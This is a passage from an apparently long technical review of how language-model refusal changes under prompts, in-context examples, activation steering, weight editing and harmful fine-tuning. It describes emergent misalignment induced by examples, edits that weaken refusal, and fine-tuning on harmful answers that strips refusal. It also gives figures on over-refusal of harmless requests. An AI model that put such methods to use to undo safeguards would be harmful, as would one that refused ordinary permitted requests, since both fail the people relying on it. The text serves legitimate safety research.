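| Qwen3 8B | 68.9% | 84.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 73.8% | 88.7% | 5.9% | 14.4% |

The last two columns of figures measure refusal directly, and over-refusal at least doubled in every model. The first two don't measure it directly, because a response can be safe without being a refusal.

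The effect was largest on prompts that the model was already fairly likely to refuse. The sentence raised Qwen3 8B's refusal rate from 15% to 41% on harmless prompts chosen because they look especially harmful, but only from 3.2% to 4.8% on an easier set. When the model could instead look up detailed safety rules while it worked, it refused 72% of the harder prompts.

Qwen3 8B is also the model in which descriptions of the user almost never produced a refusal. The two studies used different requests, so they are only loosely comparable, but the location of refusal in the weights cannot explain why one prompt works and another doesn't in the same model.

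Prompts can also make a model refuse questions on a chosen subject. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes putting six refused questions about an author in the prompt so that the model will decline further questions about that author. *ICCU* (2026) uses written rules instead, and reports that models refused more than 90% of questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in most tests, but few general knowledge questions.

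*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares examples in a prompt with fine-tuning more directly. It puts safety examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The examples contained a statement of refusal, a reason for refusing, or both. As with fine-tuning on similar responses, giving only the reason led to fewer mistaken refusals. Examples in a prompt can therefore affect what a model refuses, and the effect depends on their wording.

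Even refusal trained into a model's weights can depend on a cue in the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, with half of the training prompts telling it to do so. Without that instruction at test time, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. This was refusal for lack of knowledge, and refusal on grounds of harm may depend less on instructions.

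### Broad changes from a few examples

Some of the largest effects of short prompts involve harmful answers to harmless questions. Emergent misalignment is a broad change in a model's behaviour after it learns from bad examples on one narrow subject. Researchers first found it after fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in 11 models by putting 16 examples of bad medical, financial or sports advice in each prompt, then asking harmless questions on other subjects.

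With the examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, and two Qwen models gave none. Without the examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 24% when the examples were merely common misconceptions, and a few misaligned answers appeared with only two examples.

Afonin and colleagues suggest that models learn in training both to be safe and to continue the pattern in the prompt, and that these two aims conflict. To test this, they told four models which to put first. Putting safety first cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 24% to 1%, and putting the context first raised it to 41%. Three of the four models changed as predicted in both directions, but Grok 4's rate stayed at about 7% when it was told to put the context first.

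The effect of examples can also depend on how the prompt presents them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight harmful answers either as earlier replies by an assistant or as documents to consult. Misaligned answers to other questions were 30 to 32 percentage points more common when the harmful answers appeared as replies, and the rate stayed below 1% when they appeared as documents. Several other models showed no difference between the two formats.

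These experiments measured bad answers to ordinary questions, so they don't show that a few examples can make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They do show that a short prompt can change behaviour that safety training was meant to establish. They also show that a null result can generalise poorly. An earlier study, which Afonin and colleagues cite, found no emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with as many as 256 examples of insecure code, but far fewer examples were enough with other models and subjects.

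### Harmless and harmful examples

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, studied refusal itself, using prompts with up to 128 examples of an assistant complying with a request. They varied how many of these requests were harmful, then gave four models 1,404 new harmful requests, each with two random selections of examples.

With only four examples in the prompt, the mix of harmless and harmful ones already made a statistically significant difference to refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B. The examples therefore did not simply teach these models to comply, because harmless and harmful ones would then have had the same effect. GPT-OSS 20B continued to refuse most harmful requests however many examples the prompt contained. The significant differences may still be small, because each condition had about 2,800 responses,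 enough to detect changes that a test on 100 prompts would probably miss.

To separate the two kinds of example, Dai and Patel fitted an equation for the probability $p$ that a model complies with a harmful request:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \ln(N_b + 1)$$

The left side is the log-odds of compliance, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of complying to the probability of refusing. $N_h$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples. If $\beta_2$ is negative, adding harmless examples makes the model more likely to refuse.

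The coefficient for harmless examples was about −0.18 in Llama and −0.20 in Gemma. By this equation, ten harmless examples would cut the odds of compliance by 35% in Llama and 38% in Gemma, and raise them by 8% in GPT-OSS. Harmless examples had no significant effect in OLMo. These estimates come from prompts that also contained 8 to 32 harmful examples, so they may not hold for prompts with only harmless ones. Still, they suggest that ten harmless examples would rarely weaken refusal much. If the original null result came from harmless examples, it would be unsurprising wherever refusal is located.

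Dai and Patel used OLMo versions released from different stages of training to trace how the effect of harmless examples develops. After supervised fine-tuning alone, $\beta_2$ was 0.09, which means ten harmless examples would raise the odds of compliance with a harmful request by about 25%. After direct preference optimisation, the effect was no longer detectable. The model seems to have stopped generalising from ordinary helpfulness to compliance with harmful requests. Dai and Patel leave open whether its internal representations changed correspondingly, and they could study the training stages of only one model.

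The order of the examples also mattered. Dai and Patel rearranged sets of 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples and found that recent examples had the most influence. Order alone changed the compliance rate by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. So the number of examples is a poor measure of how much evidence a prompt gives a model, and two tests with ten examples each may not be comparable.

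Dai and Patel also checked whether models copied the style of the examples while refusing. When every example began with the same neutral opening, Llama used that opening in 87% of its refusals. When the opening expressed willingness to help, Llama used it in 52% of its refusals. Gemma used it in 0.1% of its refusals, but in 52% of the replies in which it complied. Dai and Patel conclude that refusal in Gemma overrides anything else the model has picked up from the prompt, while in Llama, style and compliance are determined separately.

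Gemma's pattern has other possible explanations. If a refusal begins with a stock phrase, the opening stays the same even if the examples had some influence on the model. The opening may also affect the decision as well as reflect it, since a model that happens to begin with a willing phrase may then be more likely to comply.

### How ten examples can have a hidden effect

A calculation shows how examples can work steadily and still seem to do nothing. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse a harmless task, such as translating recipes, and fills the prompt with examples of an assistant declining to do it. Before any examples, the log-odds of refusal are −8, which is a probability of about 0.03%. Each example adds 0.3. After $n$ examples, the probability of refusal is

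$$p(n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,8 - 0.3n}}$$

| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds of refusal | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | 0.03% |
| 5 | −6.5 | 0.15% |
| 10 | −5.0 | 0.7% |
| 20 | −2.0 | 12% |
| 27 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 40 | 4.0 | 98% |

Ten examples make the odds of refusal 20 times higher, but the model still refuses fewer than one request in a hundred. A researcher who tried 100 requests would see no refusals about half the time, and might conclude that the examples have no effect. With another 17 examples, the model would refuse about half of requests.

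The calculation doesn't depend on where refusal is stored. The table would be the same whether the starting value of −8 came from 50 neurons in one layer or from small contributions across the whole network. So if ten examples fail to change refusal, that is little evidence about where it is stored.

Real models may not follow this curve, and the effect of each example may depend on its subject. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that examples in a prompt can make a model adopt a persona, such as the Terminator or a US president. This happened in three models, to varying degrees, but not with examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names.

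The log-odds would rise more slowly under the equation that Dai and Patel used, which depends on the logarithm of the number of examples. If the log-odds in the recipe case again started at −8 and reached −5 after ten examples, the model would need about 600 examples to reach even odds. A researcher who stopped testing at ten examples could not distinguish this curve from the straight line, which reaches even odds at 27.

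The effect may also level off. In *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) found that examples made harmful output more probable even in Llama models whose behaviour didn't change, but that the probability then plateaued. If the log-odds in the recipe case stopped rising at −4, the model would refuse less than 2% of the time, however long the prompt was.

Measuring log-odds would help tell these cases apart, because log-odds can shift long before the answers change. Researchers would still need to read complete replies, because a model can stop giving a stock refusal and still not help, as Qwen3 4B did.

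### Three explanations

The idea that refusal is hard-coded combines two claims, that refusal is stored in specific weights and that it can't change. Examples in a prompt can't alter any of the model's weights, so a refusal mechanism spread over all the layers would be as fixed as one confined to a few neurons. Some theories treat in-context learning as an implicit change to the weights, but even under those theories the stored weights stay the same.

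Examples do change activations, including those of the neurons that produce refusal. For instance, the 50 neurons that Liu, Li and Wu identified in Qwen3 4B respond when small changes to a prompt disrupt refusal. For localised storage to explain why a few examples often fail to change refusal, the relevant neurons would have to be insensitive to what the examples add. They could be, but so could a mechanism spread widely across the model.

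Another explanation is that training gives the model a strong prior, a preference for refusing or answering that exists before it sees any examples. Ten examples may shift that preference too little to change the answer. This fits the finding by Xhonneux and colleagues that probabilities can change while behaviour stays the same. It also fits the effect of the one-sentence instruction in Qwen3, which was largest on harmless prompts the model already refused fairly often. But anyone can explain a null result by saying that the prior must have been stronger. To test this explanation, researchers would have to estimate each example's effect from small changes in log-odds, then predict how many examples would change the answer.

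The remaining explanation is that some process overrides the context once the model has decided to refuse. This could explain why Gemma's refusals ignore the style of the examples, but it cannot explain why examples would fail to change the decision itself. Examples did influence whether Gemma refused, and their order affected Gemma more than it affected any other model. GPT-OSS is a better candidate because it used a standard refusal and hardly responded to examples at all, though a very strong prior in favour of the standard refusal would look much the same.

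These explanations are also compatible. A strong prior could be stored in a few neurons, or an override could depend on weights throughout the network. The evidence so far favours a strong prior as at least part of the answer, because a strong prior accounts for both the failures and the gradual effects. The same evidence doesn't particularly favour localised storage.

### An experiment that could separate them

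To find out whether location matters, researchers need models that refuse equally strongly but store refusal in different places. They could train two copies of one chat model to refuse the same harmless task, such as translating recipes, changing only a small set of neurons in the first copy and weights in every layer in the second. They would stop training when both copies had the same log-odds of refusal on the same test requests.

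They would then add examples of an assistant doing the task, measuring the log-odds after every few. If localised storage makes refusal resistant to examples, the first copy should change more slowly than the second. If the strength of the prior matters instead, both should change at about the same rate. A third copy, with the same neurons as the first trained to refuse more strongly, should then need more examples than the first, even though its refusal is in the same place.

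Testing for an override requires longer prompts, perhaps with several hundred examples. If refusal comes from a prior, it should keep declining as examples are added, though possibly very slowly, whereas an override should make the decline stop while the model is still refusing. A second test could give every example the same harmless formatting quirk, placed at the end of the reply so that it doesn't compete with a stock opening. If the quirk appears in the model's refusals, the examples are still influencing its replies. An override becomes more plausible if the quirk appears only when the model complies.

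Activation patching could show whether the examples work through the trained neurons. Researchers would save those neurons' activations from a run with enough examples to stop the refusal, then copy them into a run with no examples. If the model now does the task, the prompt can switch off refusal in the neurons where it is stored. If the model still refuses, the examples may act elsewhere, or other parts of the model may produce the refusal when these neurons don't.

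The experiment would also need to control for prompt length, by pairing each prompt with one that has the same number of unrelated examples, and for order, by shuffling the examples between runs. The researchers should repeat the comparison with several sets of trained neurons, because one set might be unusually easy or hard to influence for reasons unrelated to its size.

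## Must the weights be changed to change refusal?

If refusal is hard-coded, as one explanation of the failed few-shot prompts suggests, it may seem that nothing short of retraining or editing could change it. The argument has three steps:

1. A few of a model's weights store its refusal behaviour.
2. A prompt cannot alter weights.
3. Therefore, only a direct update to those weights can change refusal.

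A model's behaviour depends on its input as well as its weights, so a prompt could change whether the model refuses without altering any weights. Any model that gives different answers to different questions already changes its behaviour while its weights stay the same. In some models a few weights may account for many refusals, but that doesn't mean those weights must be changed to change refusal. A prompt leaves all the weights unchanged, whether refusal depends on a few of them or is widely spread.

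A prompt can switch off a neuron that promotes refusal without changing the neuron's weights. Suppose the neuron is on when $w \cdot h$ is positive, where $w = (2, -1)$ is its fixed weights and $h$ is the activation that reaches it. A request produces $h = (1, 1)$, so $w \cdot h = 1$ and the neuron is on. Adding a sentence to the prompt adds $(0, 2)$ to the activation. Now $h = (1, 3)$ and $w \cdot h = -1$, so the neuron is off.

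### Fixed weights, different refusals

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of shift in eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They gave each model 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, with and without a safety prompt (a short instruction to behave safely). The harmful and harmless questions were built around the same verbs, as in "how to dispose of evidence" and "how to dispose of recycling".

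The standard Llama 2 safety prompt cut OpenChat 3.5's compliance with harmful questions from 67% to 12%. Llama 2 complied with none of them even without the prompt, which mainly raised its refusal rate on harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

A safety prompt could work by helping a model recognise harm or by making it more inclined to refuse. Zheng and colleagues found that the models' activations already separated harmful questions from harmless ones without a safety prompt, and that adding one didn't noticeably improve the separation. It moved both groups in similar directions, generally towards more refusal. They measured this at the last layer, just before the model chooses its first word, so the shift partly reflects the change in behaviour itself. The lack of improvement in separation is more informative, and it fits Zhao and colleagues' evidence that models represent harmfulness and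 refusal separately.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, reached a similar conclusion from behaviour alone. They tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with system prompts that set different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones, their two measures are

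$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means it refuses more readily overall.

The system prompts mostly changed $c$. It averaged 0.302 with prompts that prioritised refusing and 0.553 with prompts that prioritised answering, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in all 13 models. More detailed instructions also lowered $c$, but $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. With $d'$ at 2.4 and these average values of $c$, a model would refuse about 82% of harmful and 7% of harmless requests when told to prioritise refusing, compared with 74% and 4% when told to prioritise answering.

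These averages obscure small effects of prompts on $d'$ that differed between models. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence is stronger for the ten open-weight models.

Prompts can also be made of trained numbers instead of words, which may make them more selective. Zheng and colleagues replaced the safety prompt's words with adjustable numbers. They trained these numbers, without changing the models' weights, to push harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. On a standard set of harmful requests, compliance fell from 10.3% with the original Llama 2 safety prompt to 1.4% with the trained version, and the models' general performance held up.

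Refusal can vary in other ways while the weights stay fixed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that in four open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, refusal depends partly on that written reasoning. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in models that run the same layers several times, refusal depends on the number of passes.

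### A prompt as a temporary weight change

In a mathematical sense, a prompt does act like a weight update. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved this for a simple transformer block in *Learning without training*, and Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) extended the proof to the designs that current models use in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*.

Let $x$ be the vector that would reach an MLP at some token without the prompt, and let $a$ be what the prompt adds to it through attention. The MLP first multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, so with the prompt it computes $W(x + a)$. The aim is to find a change $D$ to the matrix that gives the same result from $x$ alone:

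$$W(x + a) = (W + D)x$$

Subtracting $Wx$ from both sides leaves $Dx = Wa$. One solution is

$$D = \frac{(Wa)\,x^{\top}}{|x|^2}$$

This works because $x^{\top}x = |x|^2$, so multiplying $D$ by $x$ gives $Wa$. Many other matrices satisfy the equation, but Dherin and colleagues show that $D$ changes the weights least, measured by the sum of the squared changes. $D$ also has rank one, so it responds only to the part of an input along $x$, and its output is always a multiple of $Wa$.

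For example, take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $Wa = (1, 0)$ and $|x|^2 = 25$, so

$$D = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.12 & 0.16 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the prompt, the original matrix turns $(4, 4)$ into $(4, 8)$. The changed matrix gives the same output without the prompt, because it turns $(3, 4)$ into $(3, 8) + (1, 0) = (4, 8)$.

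Now keep the same $D$ and give it the input $(4, -3)$, which is at right angles to $x$:

$$D\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.12 \times 4 - 0.16 \times 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The change has no effect on this input, $(4, -3)$. The changed matrix gives $(4, -6)$, the same output as the original model without a prompt. If the prompt adds the same $a$ here, the original model computes $W(5, -3) = (5, -6)$. Matching the prompt's effect on this input requires a different change, with $0.16$ and $-0.12$ in the top row.

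Adding the two changes gives a matrix that works for both inputs but fails on others. For $(-3, -4)$ it subtracts 1 from the first number, where the prompt would add 1. Negating a matrix's input negates its output, so no fixed change to $W$ can add the same vector to the output for every input. A constant added after the multiplication could do that, but in a real model the prompt contributes a different $a$ at each token.

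The prompt's contribution also travels past the MLP along the residual stream, so for the full result Goldwaser and colleagues change the weights that scale or write the MLP's output as well as $W$. They work upwards through the network, matching each layer's output before calculating the changes for the next.

The test used a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and a prompt asking for a weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. At high numerical precision, the changed model without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original model with it. At lower precision, the two chose the same token 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the calculation restored full agreement.

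Goldwaser and colleagues recalculated the weight changes for every token, using the original model's run with the full prompt. Each set of changes describes the prompt's effect at one token, and the model never makes or saves them. The equivalence between a prompt and these changes therefore doesn't make the prompt a lasting edit, and it doesn't support the claim that only a lasting edit can change refusal.

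Making the effect last requires an approximation. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, combined the temporary changes from many examples into one fixed change that fits them as closely as possible on average. They tested it on the same size of Gemma 3 model. At adding or multiplying short lists of numbers, the edited model was as accurate without instructions as the original was with them. In a test of rewriting toxic comments, it cut the toxic share from 91% to 6%, close to the 7% the original model achieved with instructions.

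The edited model named a country's capital correctly 47.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the prompted model. Edits that taught the model new facts also became much less reliable when a question was worded differently from the examples. Mazzawi and colleagues did not test refusal, but an edit meant to change refusal could fail in the same way on requests unlike those used to calculate the edit.

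### Steering only when a condition is met

Ordinary steering adds the same refusal vector whatever the user asks. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a second vector that decides when to steer. Leaving aside some details, their rule is

$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha v$$

where $\alpha v$ is the refusal vector at its chosen strength, as in ordinary steering, and $s$ measures how closely the activation $h$ aligns with a condition vector $c$. The function $f$ is 1 if $s$ falls on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. The check happens once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the software adds the refusal vector at chosen layers for every token of the reply.

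Lee and colleagues built a condition vector for harmful requests by comparing activations on 4,050 harmful prompts with activations on ordinary instructions. They then tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of each set that the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, ordinary steering | Harmful, conditional steering | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, ordinary steering | Harmless, conditional steering |
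|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

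Conditional steering kept most of the extra refusals of harmful prompts, while refusals of harmless ones rose by at most 6.6 percentage points. Gupta and Tanwisuth's measure, $d'$, was about 1.5 in Hermes 2 Pro before steering. Ordinary steering lowered it to 0.7, and conditional steering raised it to 2.9.

The test was fairly easy, though. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, so the results provide little evidence about harmless requests that look harmful. A language model wrote the harmful training prompts as variations on questions from the same benchmark as the test prompts, so refusal rates might be lower on unfamiliar kinds of harm.

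Lee and colleagues also built condition vectors for five narrower categories, including hate speech, legal opinions and health advice. They could combine these into rules, such as refusing any request that involves hate speech or legal opinions. Reversing the comparison made a model refuse everything outside one category, which might suit a health assistant. The model then also refused requests in categories they had not used to build the vectors, such as gambling and financial advice.

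Confining a model to one category worked better when that category was very different from the others. Hate speech, for example, was easier to separate than legal opinions. The method also has to be tuned carefully, because the best threshold for detecting harmful prompts was between 0.4 and 0.6 in Zephyr, while thresholds in Hermes 2 Pro were between 0 and 0.1. Still, the experiments show that refusal can be changed selectively without updating the weights.

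### What a weight change adds

A weight change stays in effect without a prompt or any software intervening as the model runs. Anyone who copies the edited weights also copies the change.

Engineers can sometimes get this persistence by building steering into the weights. Steering that multiplies an activation by a fixed matrix can be merged with the weight matrix that produced the activation, because multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product. Steering that adds a constant vector can't be merged into a weight matrix, for the same reason that no single $D$ could reproduce the prompt in the earlier example. *WAQS* (2026) describes a form of steering that adapts to the input and can still be merged into a model's weights, so steering and weight editing overlap.

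Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested how durable such edits are. In each of five models, they made one edit that shortened replies and another that weakened refusal, then gave the edited models ordinary further training. On average, this training reversed only 0.4% of the edits' changes to the weights.

The behaviour was less durable. The edit that weakened refusal lost 69% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning on data in which roughly one example in a thousand was a refusal. It lost 2% after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that training used different data and settings, so the comparison doesn't show that either method preserves the edit better. The edit for shorter replies kept 73% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning, though in two of the five models it lost most or all of its effect.

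Refusal evidently returned without the edit being reversed. A lasting change to particular weights therefore does not guarantee a lasting change in behaviour, and Glass and colleagues recommend retesting an edited model after any further training.

Changing the weights is also not necessarily more precise. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ways of adapting a model. It describes prompting as taking few resources but sensitive to wording, full fine-tuning as reliable on its target task but resource-intensive and prone to unintended changes elsewhere, and steering as local and easy to reverse. But steering refusal can also affect harmless prompts. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, ordinary steering made most models refuse at least 80% of them. Direct edits can have similar side effects, such as the over-refusal and weaker mathematics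 in Eswar and colleagues' experiments.

| Method | Persistence | Precision for refusal | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Lasts while the text is in the prompt | Written prompts mostly change how readily the model refuses overall | The model's input |
| Steering | Lasts while the software applies it | Poor when applied to every request, much better with a condition on clear-cut cases | The activations of the running model |
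| Weight editing | Stays in every copy of the weights, but further training can undo its effect | Varies with the edit, and other abilities may suffer | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes them |

A company that runs its own model can use any of these methods, because it controls the system prompt and the software as well as the weights. A developer that releases its weights can't make other people keep a system prompt or run steering software, so it has to change the weights before release if it wants the released copies to refuse differently by default. Anyone who downloads the weights can still train them further.

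## Does finding where refusal sits show where to edit?

An engineer editing a model's weights has to choose which ones to change. The obvious choice is the weights where researchers have located the behaviour. Researchers first tested this approach carefully on factual knowledge, and a 2026 study has since tested a version of it on refusal.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, already recalled correctly. For each fact, the paper compared where the model seemed to store it with how well an edit worked at different layers.

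To find where the model carried a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the intact model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the encoding of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then copy clean activations from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

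$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the restored activations brought the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

The edits used ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Each edit's score was the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects.

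Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, where ROME makes its edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect for that fact and layer raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages make the result look a little stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects edits failing at the last layer. Nearly all the other edits succeeded, which leaves little variation in success for tracing to explain.

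But tracing also predicted edit success poorly where success varied more. When Hase and colleagues erased facts by fine-tuning a single layer, the choice of layer explained 64.3% of the variation in success, and tracing added only 0.3 percentage points. When they reworded the questions about facts edited with ROME, the layer explained 27.9% and tracing added 2.4 points. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 points of the variation in the main score, and the largest gain came on an artificial task designed to resemble tracing.

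Facts might also be spread so widely that every layer holds part of them, so Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added 0.2 points with ROME.

### How an edit can work somewhere else

Suppose five middle layers each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", and no layer adds to the score for "Paris". An edit to a different layer that adds 8 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer to "Paris", even though the five layers contribute as before. Tracing would correctly find those five layers, but the successful edit would be in a different one.

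Hase and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in GPT-J. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They did not test this explanation, and they point out a difficulty with it, which is that later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where new information enters.

In their work on truthfulness, Wang and Veitch similarly found that editing random sets of 16 attention heads often worked as well as editing chosen ones. They then tried editing single heads. Five of 24 heads picked at random worked as well, though none of the five carried especially clear information about truthfulness. Even a very small edit that works almost perfectly is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made.

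Later studies of facts have more mixed results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt was worded, so even if tracing were a good guide, it would be hard to choose which layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing effect and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 in one model. The correlation was only 0.33 in the other because edits kept working well in layers where the tracing effect had dropped. These correlations compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues also compared individual facts, so even the 0.98 doesn't directly contradict their findings.

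The kind of localisation may matter too. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that edits are more robust when they target the MLPs that look up a fact than when they target the components that causal tracing identifies, which may only pass the fact on. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise notes that activation patching alone doesn't show which weights implement a behaviour.

All these methods are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which weights hold a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) notes that comparing localisation methods with each other shows only whether they agree. It solves this by choosing which weights will store some new knowledge before the model learns it, so researchers can check the methods against a known location.

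Location could matter more or less for editing refusal than for editing facts, because a fact answers a narrow set of questions, while a model can give much the same refusal to thousands of unrelated requests. Hase and colleagues also tested only two fairly small models, neither trained to refuse.

### What harmful training damages

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, asked whether locating refusal shows a developer what to protect. (They are a different team from Lee, Padhi and colleagues, who developed conditional steering.) They fine-tuned six chat models from four families on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using three random seeds for each condition. The models refused at least 91% of harmful test requests before this training and at most 6% after training on 100 examples.

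The researchers first checked whether the damaged models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations and applied it, unchanged, to the damaged model's. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. At four depths in each of the six models, the scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.995. A classifier given only the words of the prompts scored about 0.84, and the activation classifier scored higher in 67 of 72 comparisons.

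Lee and colleagues ran the same kind of test on three base models that had never had safety training. These scored between 0.907 and 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models made from them. Most of the ability to separate the prompts therefore comes from pretraining. Its survival doesn't show that the models' safety training also survived, and is weak evidence about refusal.

The damage did shift the classifier's scores as a whole. Harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones, but the original cut-off no longer fell between the two groups. With that cut-off, the classifier's accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72 comparisons. Resetting the cut-off with harmless prompts alone recovered part of the lost accuracy, but in some cases reduced it further.

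### Where clean activations restore refusal

Lee and colleagues ran the original and damaged models side by side on the same text to find where refusal could be recovered. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's entire residual stream with the original's, for the prompt and every token of the reply. The damaged model's remaining layers then processed the replaced stream.

Refusal returned abruptly as Lee and colleagues moved this replacement deeper. In Llama 3.1 8B, clean activations at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of requests, while clean activations at layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%, compared with 92% to 96% for the original model. They defined the recovery depth as the shallowest layer tested at which refusal reached half its maximum under patching. For Llama after 100 harmful examples, this was layer 15 with all three seeds in the runs used for the comparison below.

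They also tried activations from other prompts, to check whether just any activations would turn a harmful answer into a refusal. Clean activations from a harmless prompt hardly ever did. Activations from a different harmful prompt did so about half the time at layer 18 and nearly always at layer 27. By layer 27, the residual stream seems to carry a refusal that no longer depends much on which harmful request prompted it.

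Patching at a given layer replaces the combined result of all the layers up to that point. The success at layer 15 therefore means that Llama's later layers could still produce a refusal when given clean input, even though training had changed them too. It doesn't mean that layer 15 stores refusal. This result makes the layers up to the recovery depth a natural thing to protect.

### Freezing the layers

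Lee and colleagues estimated a recovery depth for each model, then repeated the harmful training with every layer up to that depth frozen, so that only the weights of later layers could change. The table shows the results with 100 harmful examples. Layers are numbered from 0, and ranges cover the different seeds.

| Model | Layers frozen | Harmful requests refused before training | Refused after training with layers frozen | Recovery depth, nothing frozen | Recovery depth, layers frozen |
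|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 31 | 35–40 |
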